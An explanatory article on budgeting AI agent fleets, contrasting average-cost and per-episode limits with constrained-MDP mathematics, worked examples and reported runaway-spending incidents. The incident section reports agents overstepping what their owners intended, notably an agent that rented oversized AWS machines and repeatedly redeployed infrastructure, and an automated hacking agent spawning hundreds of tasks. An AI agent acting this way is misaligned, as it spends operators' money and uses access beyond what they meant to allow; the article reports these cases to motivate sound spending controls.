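# Limiting the resource use of AI agent fleets: average budgets and per-episode budgets

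## Budgets, episodes and the kinds of limit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions one after another, such as searching the web, running code or querying a database, until it finishes a task or gives up. Many of these actions cost money. A commercial API (an interface that lets a program use another company's service) charges by the call or by the token, a fragment of text that language-model companies use as a billing unit. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), a set of 304 test tasks with a stated budget and priced actions, also includes more expensive choices, such as premium tools and handing the problem to a person. Earlier benchmarks mostly measured whether the agent completed the task, and usually reported its resource use only afterwards.

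An agent that answers customers' questions might pay for a search service each time it looks something up. An easy question might need two searches and a muddled one forty. With one agent, the owner can read the bill and decide whether the answers were worth it. An organisation that runs a thousand such agents cannot check every bill, so it sets a limit in advance. It must decide whether that limit applies to the average task, to every single task, or to the total for the whole fleet, meaning all the agents that draw on the same money or the same network connection. These limits guarantee different things, and an organisation can easily set one while believing it has set another.

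### Policy, reward, cost and episode

The theory of such limits is older than language models, and most of it now belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. For a language-model agent, the state is the text so far, including tool outputs. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the language model itself as the policy. The reward $r(s,a)$ measures how well the agent is doing, and the cost $c(s,a)$ is how much of the limited resource the action uses. An agent can have more than one cost. For example, *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) uses one cost that counts 1 for each successful tool call and another that counts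 the tokens the model writes at each step.

An episode is one run of one agent on one task, from start to stop. If the last step is $T$, the episode's total cost is

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t, a_t).$$

$C$ is random. The same agent can use different amounts of resources each time it runs the same task, because tools return different results and the model draws its words partly at random.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts these pieces together. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the probability $\rho(s)$ that an episode starts in $s$, the reward, the cost and a budget $B$. The problem is then

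$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le B,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over all the episodes that the policy could produce. In words: among the policies whose average cost per episode stays within $B$, find the one with the highest average reward. Many papers also multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. That makes little sense for a bill. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a dollar spent at step 500 would count for less than a cent, so the formulas below leave the discount out.

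Much of this literature is called safe reinforcement learning and uses the term "safety cost". In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022), the cost is 1 when the agent breaks a safety rule, for instance when a cart balancing a pole knocks the pole against an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The mathematics needs only a number for each state and action (for some results, a number that is never negative), so the same cost can represent tokens, bytes or dollars. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) introduces the CMDP with a resource example, a wireless sensor that sends as many data packets as it can while keeping its average power consumption under a limit. The sensor may save power by waiting until the channel is good or the queue of unsent packets has grown long.

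### Five limits

The CMDP's own limit is the average budget, or expected-cost limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] \le B.$$

An average budget of $B$ limits mean resource use per episode but does not bound the worst single episode. A policy can meet it when most episodes use almost nothing and a few use many times $B$. Any bound on a single episode must come from another limit, such as a maximum number of steps combined with a maximum use per step. Setting the average budget lower as a safety margin does not generally help. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) shows that policies optimal under an average budget can exceed a strict budget by any amount, and that shrinking the budget until the overruns stop can make the policy arbitrarily bad at its task.

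A chance constraint limits how often episodes go over:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C > B) \le \delta,$$

with a small $\delta$ such as 0.01. The size of the overrun stays open. The one episode in a hundred may cost a little more than $B$ or a thousand times more.

That gap is the reason why Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, also work with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the most expensive given fraction of episodes:

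$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(C-\nu)^{+}\big]\right\} \le B.$$

The symbol $(x)^+$ means $x$ where $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the $\nu$ that minimises the expression is the level of resource use that 95 per cent of episodes stay within, and the second term adds the average excess over that level in the other 5 per cent. A policy that meets this limit also meets the average budget $B$, and at most 5 per cent of its episodes use more than $B$. But CVaR is still an average, taken over the 5 per cent of episodes that use the most, so a single one of them can use far more than $B$.

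Only the almost-sure constraint is a per-episode budget:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}(C \le B) = 1.$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies the almost-sure limit for an agent that may suffer only a fixed number of units of damage in a single run. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) points out that when costs are never negative, a limit on the final total is the same as a limit at every step, because the running total can never fall. When costs can be negative, the two limits differ. A lorry can run out of fuel halfway and still end its journey with an acceptable total if it refuels before it arrives. McMahan and Zhu's "anytime" constraint rules that out because it applies at each moment. The almost-sure limit applies to each episode separately, so a thousand episodes can each spend the full $B$. Its guarantee also holds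 only under the probabilities in the model, so it does not cover a supplier doubling its prices overnight if the designer left out that possibility.

The last of the five concerns a rate of spending over time:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b.$$

Here $b$ is an amount of resource use per step, like the sensor's average power. The contribution of any finite burst of use to the long-run average shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. An agent that stops for good after a finite number of steps therefore has an average of zero however much it used, so the formula constrains only systems that keep running. If the same policy works through one similar task after another, the long-run average equals the mean resource use per episode divided by the mean episode length. The agent can therefore get under the limit by padding its episodes with steps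 that use few resources, as well as by using less in total.

### Coverage and enforcement

These formulas describe what a limit covers, but not how it is enforced. A soft limit is a penalty, price, instruction or alert that discourages overuse but does not prevent it. A hard limit is a mechanism that blocks further resource use whatever the agent chooses, such as a gateway program that all the agents' calls must pass through.

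Coverage also extends beyond the single agent. For a fleet of $n$ agents working over $h$ time steps, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, write a shared budget $L$ as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{h}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(s_{i,t},a_{i,t}) \le L,$$

where $i$ numbers the agents. This suits money, which is gone once an agent has spent it. Bandwidth and processor time come back at every moment, and for those the limit applies to each time step separately, without the sum over $t$.

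Any kind of coverage can go with either kind of enforcement:

| What the limit covers | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| The average episode | Training puts a price on cost, and raises it while episodes average more than 2 dollars | Each new episode adds 2 dollars to a common pool, and the gateway refuses any call that the pool cannot pay for |
| Every single episode | The agent's instructions ask it to spend at most 2 dollars on the task | The gateway refuses any call that could take the episode past 2 dollars |
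| The fleet's total | The finance department gets an email when the month's spending passes 2,000 dollars | One prepaid account of 2,000 dollars, with no automatic top-up, pays for all the agents' calls |

The common pool, the least familiar of the six, keeps total spending at or below 2 dollars times the number of episodes started, so the average per episode can never exceed 2 dollars. However, a single episode can spend everything the others have added to the pool. A blocking mechanism is therefore not evidence that individual episodes are safe, and a limit of 2 dollars on every episode may be only an instruction in a prompt.

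A "hard" budget can refer to either the outcomes a limit covers or the way it is enforced, so readers need to check which is meant. De Nijs and colleagues use "hard" for a constraint that must hold in every outcome and "soft" for one that need only hold in expectation. In their example, an online advertising client's budget is hard in principle, but an advertising company that serves very many users at high speed may aim to meet it only on average, in which case the constraint counts as soft. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, likewise call a shared limit "hard" when it must hold along every possible course of events. Software engineers usually use "hard" for a limit enforced by a blocking mechanism.

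No single kind of limit does the job of all the others. Caps on single episodes bound the fleet's total only if the number of episodes is also limited, which it may not be when agents can start other agents. A shared budget bounds the total, but one agent can use all of it. An average budget makes the total of many independent episodes fairly predictable, and de Nijs and colleagues consider a limit in expectation quite reasonable for a process that repeats often. The prediction fails when episodes are not independent, for example when one faulty update reaches every agent at once. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how ATM networks, an older design for carrying voice, video and data together, combined several limits. Users who wanted guaranteed service accepted a contract on both their average and maximum traffic rates, with further terms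 on bursts.

### Why expected cost became the standard

RL research settled on expected cost largely because it is easy to compute with. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping that Eitan Altman set out at length in a 1999 monograph on CMDPs, building on work from the 1970s and 1980s. Let $\nu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times in an episode that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so one can group an episode's steps by state and action and obtain

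$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] = \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,\nu(s,a).$$

The expected reward has the same form. The frequencies $\nu$ cannot take just any values, because the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there:

$$\sum_{a} \nu(s',a) = \rho(s') + \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s' \text{ before the end.}$$

These equations are all linear in $\nu$, so finding the best policy within an average budget is a linear program, which standard software can solve. It maximises a linear sum over non-negative values of $\nu$, subject to linear equations and the budget limit $\sum c\,\nu \le B$. The policy is then $\pi(a \mid s) = \nu(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \nu(s,a')$.

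The linear program requires $P$ and one variable for every pair of state and action, which is impractical for an agent whose state is a whole conversation. Because the problem is linear, the agent can instead maximise the average of $\sum (r - \lambda c)$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty on each unit of cost. This is an ordinary RL problem with an adjusted reward. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) give this close fit between cost and reward as one reason the expected-cost limit is popular, and several of the best-known algorithms in the field build on it. The penalty $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, which training raises when the average budget is exceeded and lowers when it is not. Altman proved that, when there are finitely many states and actions, the right $\lambda$ leads to the same best value as the original limit.

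Chen and colleagues stress that a policy can be best at the right price without solving the original problem. At that price a frugal policy and a lavish one may score equally well, and the optimum can be a mixture of the two. One way to mix them is to toss a coin at the start of each episode and follow the chosen policy throughout. Another is to randomise afresh at each step. Under mild conditions, for any mixture of the first kind there is a policy of the second kind with exactly the same frequencies $\nu$, and hence the same average cost. The linear program has no variable that distinguishes the two, even though every lavish episode under the coin toss may run well over $B$.

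The other limits on an episode's total cannot be checked from $\nu$ alone, because whether $C$ exceeds $B$ depends on how expensive steps cluster within an episode, which $\nu$ does not record. The chance constraint can still be written as a limit on an average if the agent incurs a separate cost of one unit when its spending first passes $B$. The average of that cost over episodes is the probability of an overrun. But the cost depends on everything spent so far, so the running total has to become part of the state (state augmentation). More generally, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitably chosen cost, an expected-cost limit can imply a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set of states, though the two are not equivalent.

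Almost-sure limits are harder still. McMahan and Zhu proved that finding the best policy under their anytime constraint is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost, so the best policy is the best packing. One state and two actions are enough. With two budgets, such as one for tokens and one for money, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard in general. These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Still, they help explain why a field that needed workable algorithms chose the average, and the choice has lasted. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), which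 trains language-model agents to work within stated budgets, still describes a CMDP as typically bounding expected cumulative cost.

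## Runaway agents and the bills they left

The best-documented case of an agent spending far more than its owner expected comes from DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise running the kind of equipment that carries the internet. Lan Tian (2026) gives a first-hand account in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On 9 May 2026, an agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. Its owner had given it a key to an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage, and wanted the job finished before the key expired the following week.

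According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose five machines with 48 processors each, plus load balancers and other services, to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent then repeatedly deployed a template that listed all the infrastructure to create, and each deployment added another copy. After about a day, the owner noticed several credit card charges and stopped the agent. The bill came to $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894.

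These figures come from the owner. Kelly, writing for Waxell, which sells controls for agents, adds that the public record does not show whether the owner had set a spending alert. An alert might have come too late anyway, because AWS updates the figures behind its budget alerts at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. If the bill grew evenly over 24 hours, at about 270 dollars an hour, some 2,200 to 3,300 dollars could have been spent between updates. A cap on the agent's tokens would not have limited the bill, because the money went on rented machines.

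*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a weekend that Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, spent writing code with Anthropic's model Claude, partly from his phone. He paid for the tokens from a prepaid wallet. The wallet could have worked as a hard limit, stopping the work when it was empty, but Jenkins had set it to refill by 1,000 dollars each time. He learned that the weekend had cost him 1,000 dollars when he looked at a usage dashboard over dinner. Many of his staff have limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had none.

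Jenkins blames the cost at Maxio on expensive models and on conversations that went off course, in which the agent made mistakes and he kept asking for more of the same. Nothing got stuck in an endless loop. Jenkins was taking part at least some of the time, but he still did not notice the cost until he checked.

A much larger bill is harder to confirm. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems* reposts a team's account of four agents that got stuck in a conversation with one another for eleven days. The agents' costs rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth, and the total had reached $47,000 when the team shut the system down. ZenML's *Production deployment challenges and infrastructure gaps for multi-agent AI systems* adds that the agents were helping users research market data, and attributes the incident to a lack of proper monitoring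 and safeguards. Apparently the team had no limit that could have stopped the loop.

The story remains unconfirmed. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* traces it to an engineer, Teja Kusireddy, but describes two agents talking to each other instead of four. ZenML also reports that GetOnStack, the company behind the account, is developing a product to prevent such failures, so it has a commercial interest in the story. The mechanism is believable, however. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a user reports that an agent used over 100 million tokens in an endless search before the user stopped it by hand.

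Amazon's overruns have a better source, a Financial Times report on an internal meeting in July 2026. Jacobs summarises the report in *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project*. The largest overrun came from a project that used Claude to match information about authors with product listings. It cost 1.8 million dollars, 860 per cent over budget, and failed. The project had a budget, just under 190,000 dollars by those figures, but nobody noticed for five months that it had been exceeded. A logistics project overspent by 134,000 dollars, which took more than two weeks to come to light. OODA Loop's *Amazon finds cases of AI causing runaway spending on tech projects* attributes the overruns to mistakes in deployment and a lack of spending controls.

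It is unclear whether the author-matching project was a runaway. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* mentions two ways such a bill can arise: a program keeps resending the same prompt, or a job runs on the whole catalogue when a sample was intended. Both are general illustrations, not findings about this project. If the system made a great many cheap matches, only a limit on the project's total, not on each match, would have stopped it. Amazon replied that a few isolated examples do not reflect how its teams use AI.

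### Heavy use without a runaway

Uber's overspending on AI appears to have come from ordinary work. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that the AI budget he had expected to need for the year was "blown away already". The company had encouraged its engineers to use AI coding tools as much as possible and had ranked them on leaderboards by usage. The Information describes the exhausted budget as the full year's AI budget, while Quartz (2026) describes it as the year's budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

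Cockroach Labs' *How to Manage Agentic AI Costs at Scale* gives figures that would explain the overrun without any faulty session. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the share of Uber's 5,000 engineers who used Claude Code rose from 32 to 84 per cent, or from 1,600 to 4,200 people, at a cost of 500 to 2,000 dollars per engineer per month. Even if each user's spending stayed the same, the monthly bill would have grown from 0.8–3.2 million dollars to 2.1–8.4 million.

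Uber could have stayed within an average budget throughout, however many sessions people started. A per-episode budget would have cut short the longest sessions but would not have limited how many people started. Later figures fit the view that the overrun came mainly from growth in the number of sessions. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that weekly agent requests grew 9.4-fold from February, while total AI spending stayed level from April because the cost of each request fell. These figures are totals and averages, so a minority of very expensive sessions may still have contributed to the original overrun.

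The largest reported bill has the weakest evidence. *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (Axios, 2026) reports an AI consultant's claim that a client spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to put usage limits on its employees' Claude licences. The article names neither the consultant nor the client. Lichtenberg later identified the company as Amazon, but the Axios article does not support that.

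Mint cites figures from Ramp, a corporate credit card provider, showing that the 1 per cent of its clients that spend the most on AI per employee pay about 7,450 dollars per employee per month. At that rate, such a company would need roughly 67,000 employees to run up a bill of 500 million dollars in one month. If the story is true, a cap on each session would not obviously have helped there either.

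### Why costs multiply

Most of this spending comes from loops and retries, agents that start other agents, growing context, purchases made through tools, and large numbers of ordinary episodes. These causes often occur together.

A loop is hard to spot from outside because each step can be a normal request. Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the team's dashboard stayed green for all eleven days of the market-research loop. An agent that keeps retrying a failed call creates the same problem on a smaller scale. A hard limit on the cost of an episode stops both, as long as the repetition stays within one episode.

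AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* summarises a developer's unconfirmed post about an instruction to check for proposed code changes every 30 minutes. The check ran 46 times over 26 hours and, together with a second long session, cost $6,000. A per-episode budget would cover all 46 checks if the software counted the whole loop as one episode, but it would start afresh at each check if the software counted each one as a new episode.

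Context is the text that the model reads before it chooses its next action, and it usually includes everything that has happened in the episode so far. Suppose each step adds $k$ tokens and the model reads the whole history every time. Over $n$ steps it reads

$$k + 2k + \cdots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Splunk's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic AI* warns of runs that take 40 turns where 4 would do. By this formula the short run reads $10k$ tokens and the long one $820k$, so ten times as many steps require 82 times as much reading. Context can also jump in a single step. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a developer followed a coordinating agent's suggestion to check on the agents working under it. The tool copied one agent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main conversation, and a second check did the same again.

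Providers store recently processed text in a prompt cache and charge less when the model rereads it, until the cache expires. In what appears to be a follow-up to the post about the 30-minute checks, u/procrastinator_eng explains that the loops ran in several parallel sessions, and that a cache lasting five minutes instead of an hour makes a large difference to the price. A five-minute cache would have expired before each half-hourly check, so the provider would have charged the full rate for the whole history each time.

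When agents start other agents, the number of episodes can grow out of control. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an automated hacking campaign in which one worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks in 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes. If each task had its own budget of 2 dollars, the tasks could cost 552 dollars in total without any task exceeding its limit. Making the new tasks draw on the budget of the agent that created them would prevent this.

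Purchases made through tools raise a different problem. The formula for an episode's cost adds up an amount $c(s,a)$ for each action, as if the agent paid when it acted. But a rented machine keeps costing money until somebody switches it off, which may be long after the agent has stopped. The agent therefore can't know the full cost when it rents the machine, unless the rental has a fixed end. Kelly points out that tools that meter language model calls don't count this spending. In the DN42 case, one short command could create a whole set of machines, at a price unrelated to the number of tokens in the command.

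The last cause is a large number of requests, which can run up a large bill without any malfunction. Tokita reports in *OpenClaw's $1.3 Million OpenAI Bill* that in one month an open-source software project ran 100 coding agents at once. They made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, which cost $1,305,088.81. The average request used about 79,000 tokens and cost 17 cents. A few requests may have been far larger, but even models with very long contexts accept only around a million tokens at a time, so a handful of requests could not have produced that total.

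Such spending may be worthwhile, up to a point. Pike writes in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* that the agents were delivering many improvements, but that the same money would hire a pretty good engineer. The team cut the spending within days and kept most of its pace. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* describes leaked material from half a dozen companies. At one or more of them, AI spending tripled to more than $15 million a month.

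### Hostile use

People can also inflate an agent's resource use on purpose, and an average budget is particularly vulnerable to this. The expected cost depends on the policy, the tasks that arrive ($\rho$) and how the world responds to each action ($P$). Organisations estimate $\rho$ and $P$ from ordinary traffic, but an outsider who supplies the tasks, or the text that a tool returns, can change them. An agent that averaged 2 dollars per episode in testing may then average far more, even though nobody has altered it. Lan Tian recounts that DN42 members deliberately tried to waste the agent's resources, though the owner blamed the repeated deployments for the bill.

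Thieves who steal an account key bypass the agent's policy, so training the agent cannot limit what they spend. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS 10 to 15 dollars a month and was charged 14,000 dollars for a single day after attackers took its keys. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that a thief used a key belonging to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for three weeks. METR's researchers routinely use large volumes of tokens, so the extra use did not stand out. The developer of the models had donated the credits, so METR had no growing bill to alert it to the theft, and it could not at the time set a spending limit on the key.

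## A worked fleet: what an average budget permits in one episode

An invented fleet shows more exactly than the real incidents what an average budget leaves open. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 episodes with an average budget of 100 calls per episode, and each call counts as one unit of cost. In 99 per cent of episodes the agent finishes after 50 calls. In the other 1 per cent it falls into a loop, as the market-research agents reportedly did, and makes 5,000 calls before it stops. The expected cost of an episode is

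$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 0.99 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 5{,}000 = 49.5 + 50 = 99.5.$$

The fleet's average is half a call below its budget. But a looping episode uses 50 times that budget, and the ten or so looping episodes account for about half of the fleet's calls.

The fleet also meets a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.01$, because exactly 1 per cent of episodes use more than 100 calls. The loops do show up in CVaR, but its value depends on the fraction of episodes it covers. For the 1 per cent of episodes with the most calls, it is 5,000 calls. The top 5 per cent contain one looping episode for every four ordinary ones, so their average is $(5{,}000 + 4 \times 50)/5 = 1{,}040$ calls.

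An operator who does not know these probabilities has to estimate the mean from a trial, and rare loops make the estimate unreliable. A trial of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance ($0.99^{100}$) of containing no loops, in which case the operator would measure a mean of 50, half the budget. One loop would raise the measured mean to 99.5, and two would raise it to 149, about one and a half times the budget.

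Real costs are just as lopsided, though they don't split so neatly into two levels. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions by 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At list prices, the median session cost 0.61 dollars, the mean was 9.70 dollars and the 99th percentile was 178 dollars, about 18 times the mean. The top 1 per cent, some 43 sessions, therefore cost at least 7,600 of the roughly 40,400 dollars in total. Zhu and colleagues attribute the long tail to a few very long sessions, which were not necessarily loops. The skew also depends on what counts as one episode. A session can contain many user requests, and for single requests the 99th percentile was only about nine times the mean.

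Screening out difficult tasks would not remove all of this variation. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compares four runs of each coding problem by eight models and finds that the most expensive run of a problem generally costs about twice as much as the cheapest.

### How often, but never how much

An average budget does limit how common very expensive episodes can be. Let $\mathbf{1}\{C \ge a\}$ equal 1 when an episode's cost reaches some threshold $a > 0$, and 0 otherwise. Because cost is never negative,

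$$a \cdot \mathbf{1}\{C \ge a\} \le C.$$

If the cost reaches $a$, the left side is $a$, which is no more than $C$. If it does not, the left side is zero. The expected value of the indicator is the probability that $C$ reaches $a$, so taking expectations on both sides and dividing by $a$ gives Markov's inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{a}.$$

For this fleet, at most $99.5/5{,}000 = 1.99$ per cent of episodes can reach 5,000 calls. The true figure is half that; the bound is higher because the inequality also covers the case where all the other episodes use no calls. An operator who knows that every episode uses at least 50 calls can apply the inequality to the excess $C - 50$, which lowers the bound to $49.5/4{,}950$, or exactly 1 per cent.

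The inequality is almost useless close to the budget, because it allows up to 99.5 per cent of episodes to reach 100 calls and about half to reach 200. It is informative only for large overruns. Under an average budget of $B$, at most one episode in $k$ can use $k$ times $B$ or more.

The size of the overrun has no limit at all. Suppose that ordinary episodes still use 50 calls and that a fraction $p$ of episodes use $M$ calls. The mean is exactly 100 whenever

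$$M = 50 + \frac{50}{p}.$$

With $p$ at one in a hundred, the expensive episode uses 5,050 calls. At one in ten thousand it uses 500,050, and at one in a million just over 50 million. All of these fleets stay within the same average budget. An organisation that ran 1,000 episodes a day with $p$ at one in ten thousand would wait ten days, on average, for an episode of half a million calls, and until then every episode would use 50 calls.

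The worst episode needs a separate limit. For example, if an episode has at most $N$ steps and each step uses at most $m$ units of the resource, no episode can use more than $N m$. The example's figure of 5,000 calls assumes such a limit, for instance software that stops an agent after 5,000 steps of one call each. If each step could make ten calls, the worst episode would use 50,000.

Both the number of attempts and the cost of each attempt need a limit. In *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a program that chooses which language model to call for each task and whether to retry after a failure. They allow a fixed number of attempts per task and assume a known maximum response length, such as the 128,000-token limit of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the input length is also bounded, a task can cost at most the number of allowed attempts times the price of the most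 expensive possible call. Without a maximum response length, limiting attempts would not cap the cost, because a response's length is unknown until it is complete.

Most software for building agents offers a limit on steps, but developers do not always use it correctly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep making costly calls without an effective bound, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. Some developers had left the limit out, and others had put it where it did not cover the loop. One fault was in a wrapper, a piece of code through which a program calls the model. The wrapper added each exchange to the conversation and called the model again whenever the model's reply contained a web search. The loop ended only if the model stopped producing searches.

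Those 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of the total. This is not an estimate of how often agents loop, because the scan finds places in the code where a loop could run on, whether or not one ever has. It also misses agents that make no progress for reasons that do not show in the code.

### When overspending is the best policy

The loops in the example waste calls, but an agent can also exceed 100 calls because doing so makes the best use of an average budget. Suppose that only two policies are available. A cheap policy always uses 50 calls and completes 60 per cent of tasks. A thorough policy always uses 250 calls and completes 90 per cent. If the fleet follows the thorough policy in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the mean cost is $50 + 200q$, which reaches 100 at $q = 0.25$. The success rate is then

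$$0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.90 = 0.675.$$

A per-episode budget of 100 calls rules out the thorough policy, so the fleet completes 60 per cent of its tasks and leaves half its calls unused. With an average budget of 100 calls, the fleet completes 75 more tasks per thousand by letting 250 of every thousand episodes use 250 calls each.

Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, give the general formula for choosing between two language models with costs $c_1 \le B < c_2$. The cheaper model answers a question with probability

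$$\frac{c_2 - B}{c_2 - c_1},$$

which here is $150/200$, or 75 per cent. The choice ignores what the question is about, yet they describe it as often a strong baseline.

The best policy is usually a mixture, as a plot of success against cost shows. Each policy is a point, and mixing two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them. *RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark for programs that choose between models, uses such lines to find the best quality available at each cost. The best results form an upper edge made of straight segments, with single policies at the corners. A budget of 100 is a vertical line, and unless it passes through a corner, it crosses the edge at a mixture of two policies. For language-model routing, *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) proves that when the budget limits the achievable quality, some mixture costs exactly $B$ and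 achieves the best possible quality.

The Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer. With a penalty of $\lambda$ successes per call, the policy that averages 50 calls scores $0.6 - 50\lambda$ and the thorough one scores $0.9 - 250\lambda$. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 0.0015$. The fleet averages 250 calls at smaller penalties and 50 at larger ones, so only a mixture of the two policies can use the whole budget without exceeding it.

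The same reasoning applies to limits on risk. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver who wants the route with the lowest expected cost and at most a 1 per cent chance of failure. One route has an expected cost of 20 and fails 0.5 per cent of the time. The other has an expected cost of 10 and fails 1.5 per cent of the time. If the driver tosses a coin to choose between them, the expected cost is 15 and the chance of failure is exactly 1 per cent. But on half the trips the driver takes the second route, which would break the limit if taken every time.

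Ono and colleagues prove that with $K$ such limits, the best policy needs to mix at most $K + 1$ policies. A fleet with average budgets for both tokens and money would need at most three. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens the result for long-run averages, where limits with room to spare do not increase the number of policies needed. The benefit of mixing equals the duality gap, which is the difference between the best single policy's value and the value given by the best Lagrange multiplier. In the example, the multiplier gives $0.525 + 0.0015 \times 100 = 0.675$, so the gap is 7.5 percentage points.

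Randomising brings no such benefit when the limit applies to every episode. McMahan and Zhu show that an agent under their anytime constraint can replace each random choice with the action, among those it might have picked, that leads to the highest expected reward. All of those actions already kept within the budget, so the new policy does too, and its expected reward is at least as high.

An agent that can recognise difficult tasks does better than one that chooses its policy at random. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the best rule sends each question to the model with the lowest sum of expected error and $\lambda$ times cost. Suppose that the thorough policy completes every task the 50-call policy does, plus another 30 in every hundred. If the agent could identify those 30 perfectly, it could use 250 calls on each of 25 of them and 50 on each remaining task, completing 85 per cent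 of tasks at a mean of 100 calls. A quarter of the episodes would still use 250 calls, but all of them would be on tasks that need the thorough policy.

### The fleet's total

An average of 100 calls over 1,000 episodes suggests a total of 100,000, but the average budget does not guarantee it. In the fleet with loops, if $N$ episodes loop, the total is

$$50{,}000 + 4{,}950\,N.$$

Ten looping episodes bring the total to 99,500 calls, and eleven bring it to 104,450. If episodes loop independently, $N$ has a binomial distribution with mean 10. The total then exceeds 100,000 calls in about 42 per cent of runs, when $N$ is 11 or more, even though the fleet keeps its average budget.

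These overruns are mostly small. The total exceeds 150,000 calls in only about 0.15 per cent of runs, and a reserve of 140,000 would be enough in more than 99 per cent. Hoeffding's inequality, which planners use for shared budgets, puts an upper limit on how often a sum of independent quantities falls far from its mean.

Even a modest overrun can matter if service stops when the budget runs out. Qin and colleagues point out that most language-model services enforce budgets on actual spending, so one long response can leave every later task unserved. Their program therefore estimates an upper range for the next call's cost instead of its average. It weighs that estimate against the chance of success, and gives cost more weight when spending outpaces the remaining budget. With the tightest budgets they tested, it solved on average 216 mathematics questions from MATH500 and 85 science questions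 from GPQA, in each case more than twice as many as the best competing method.

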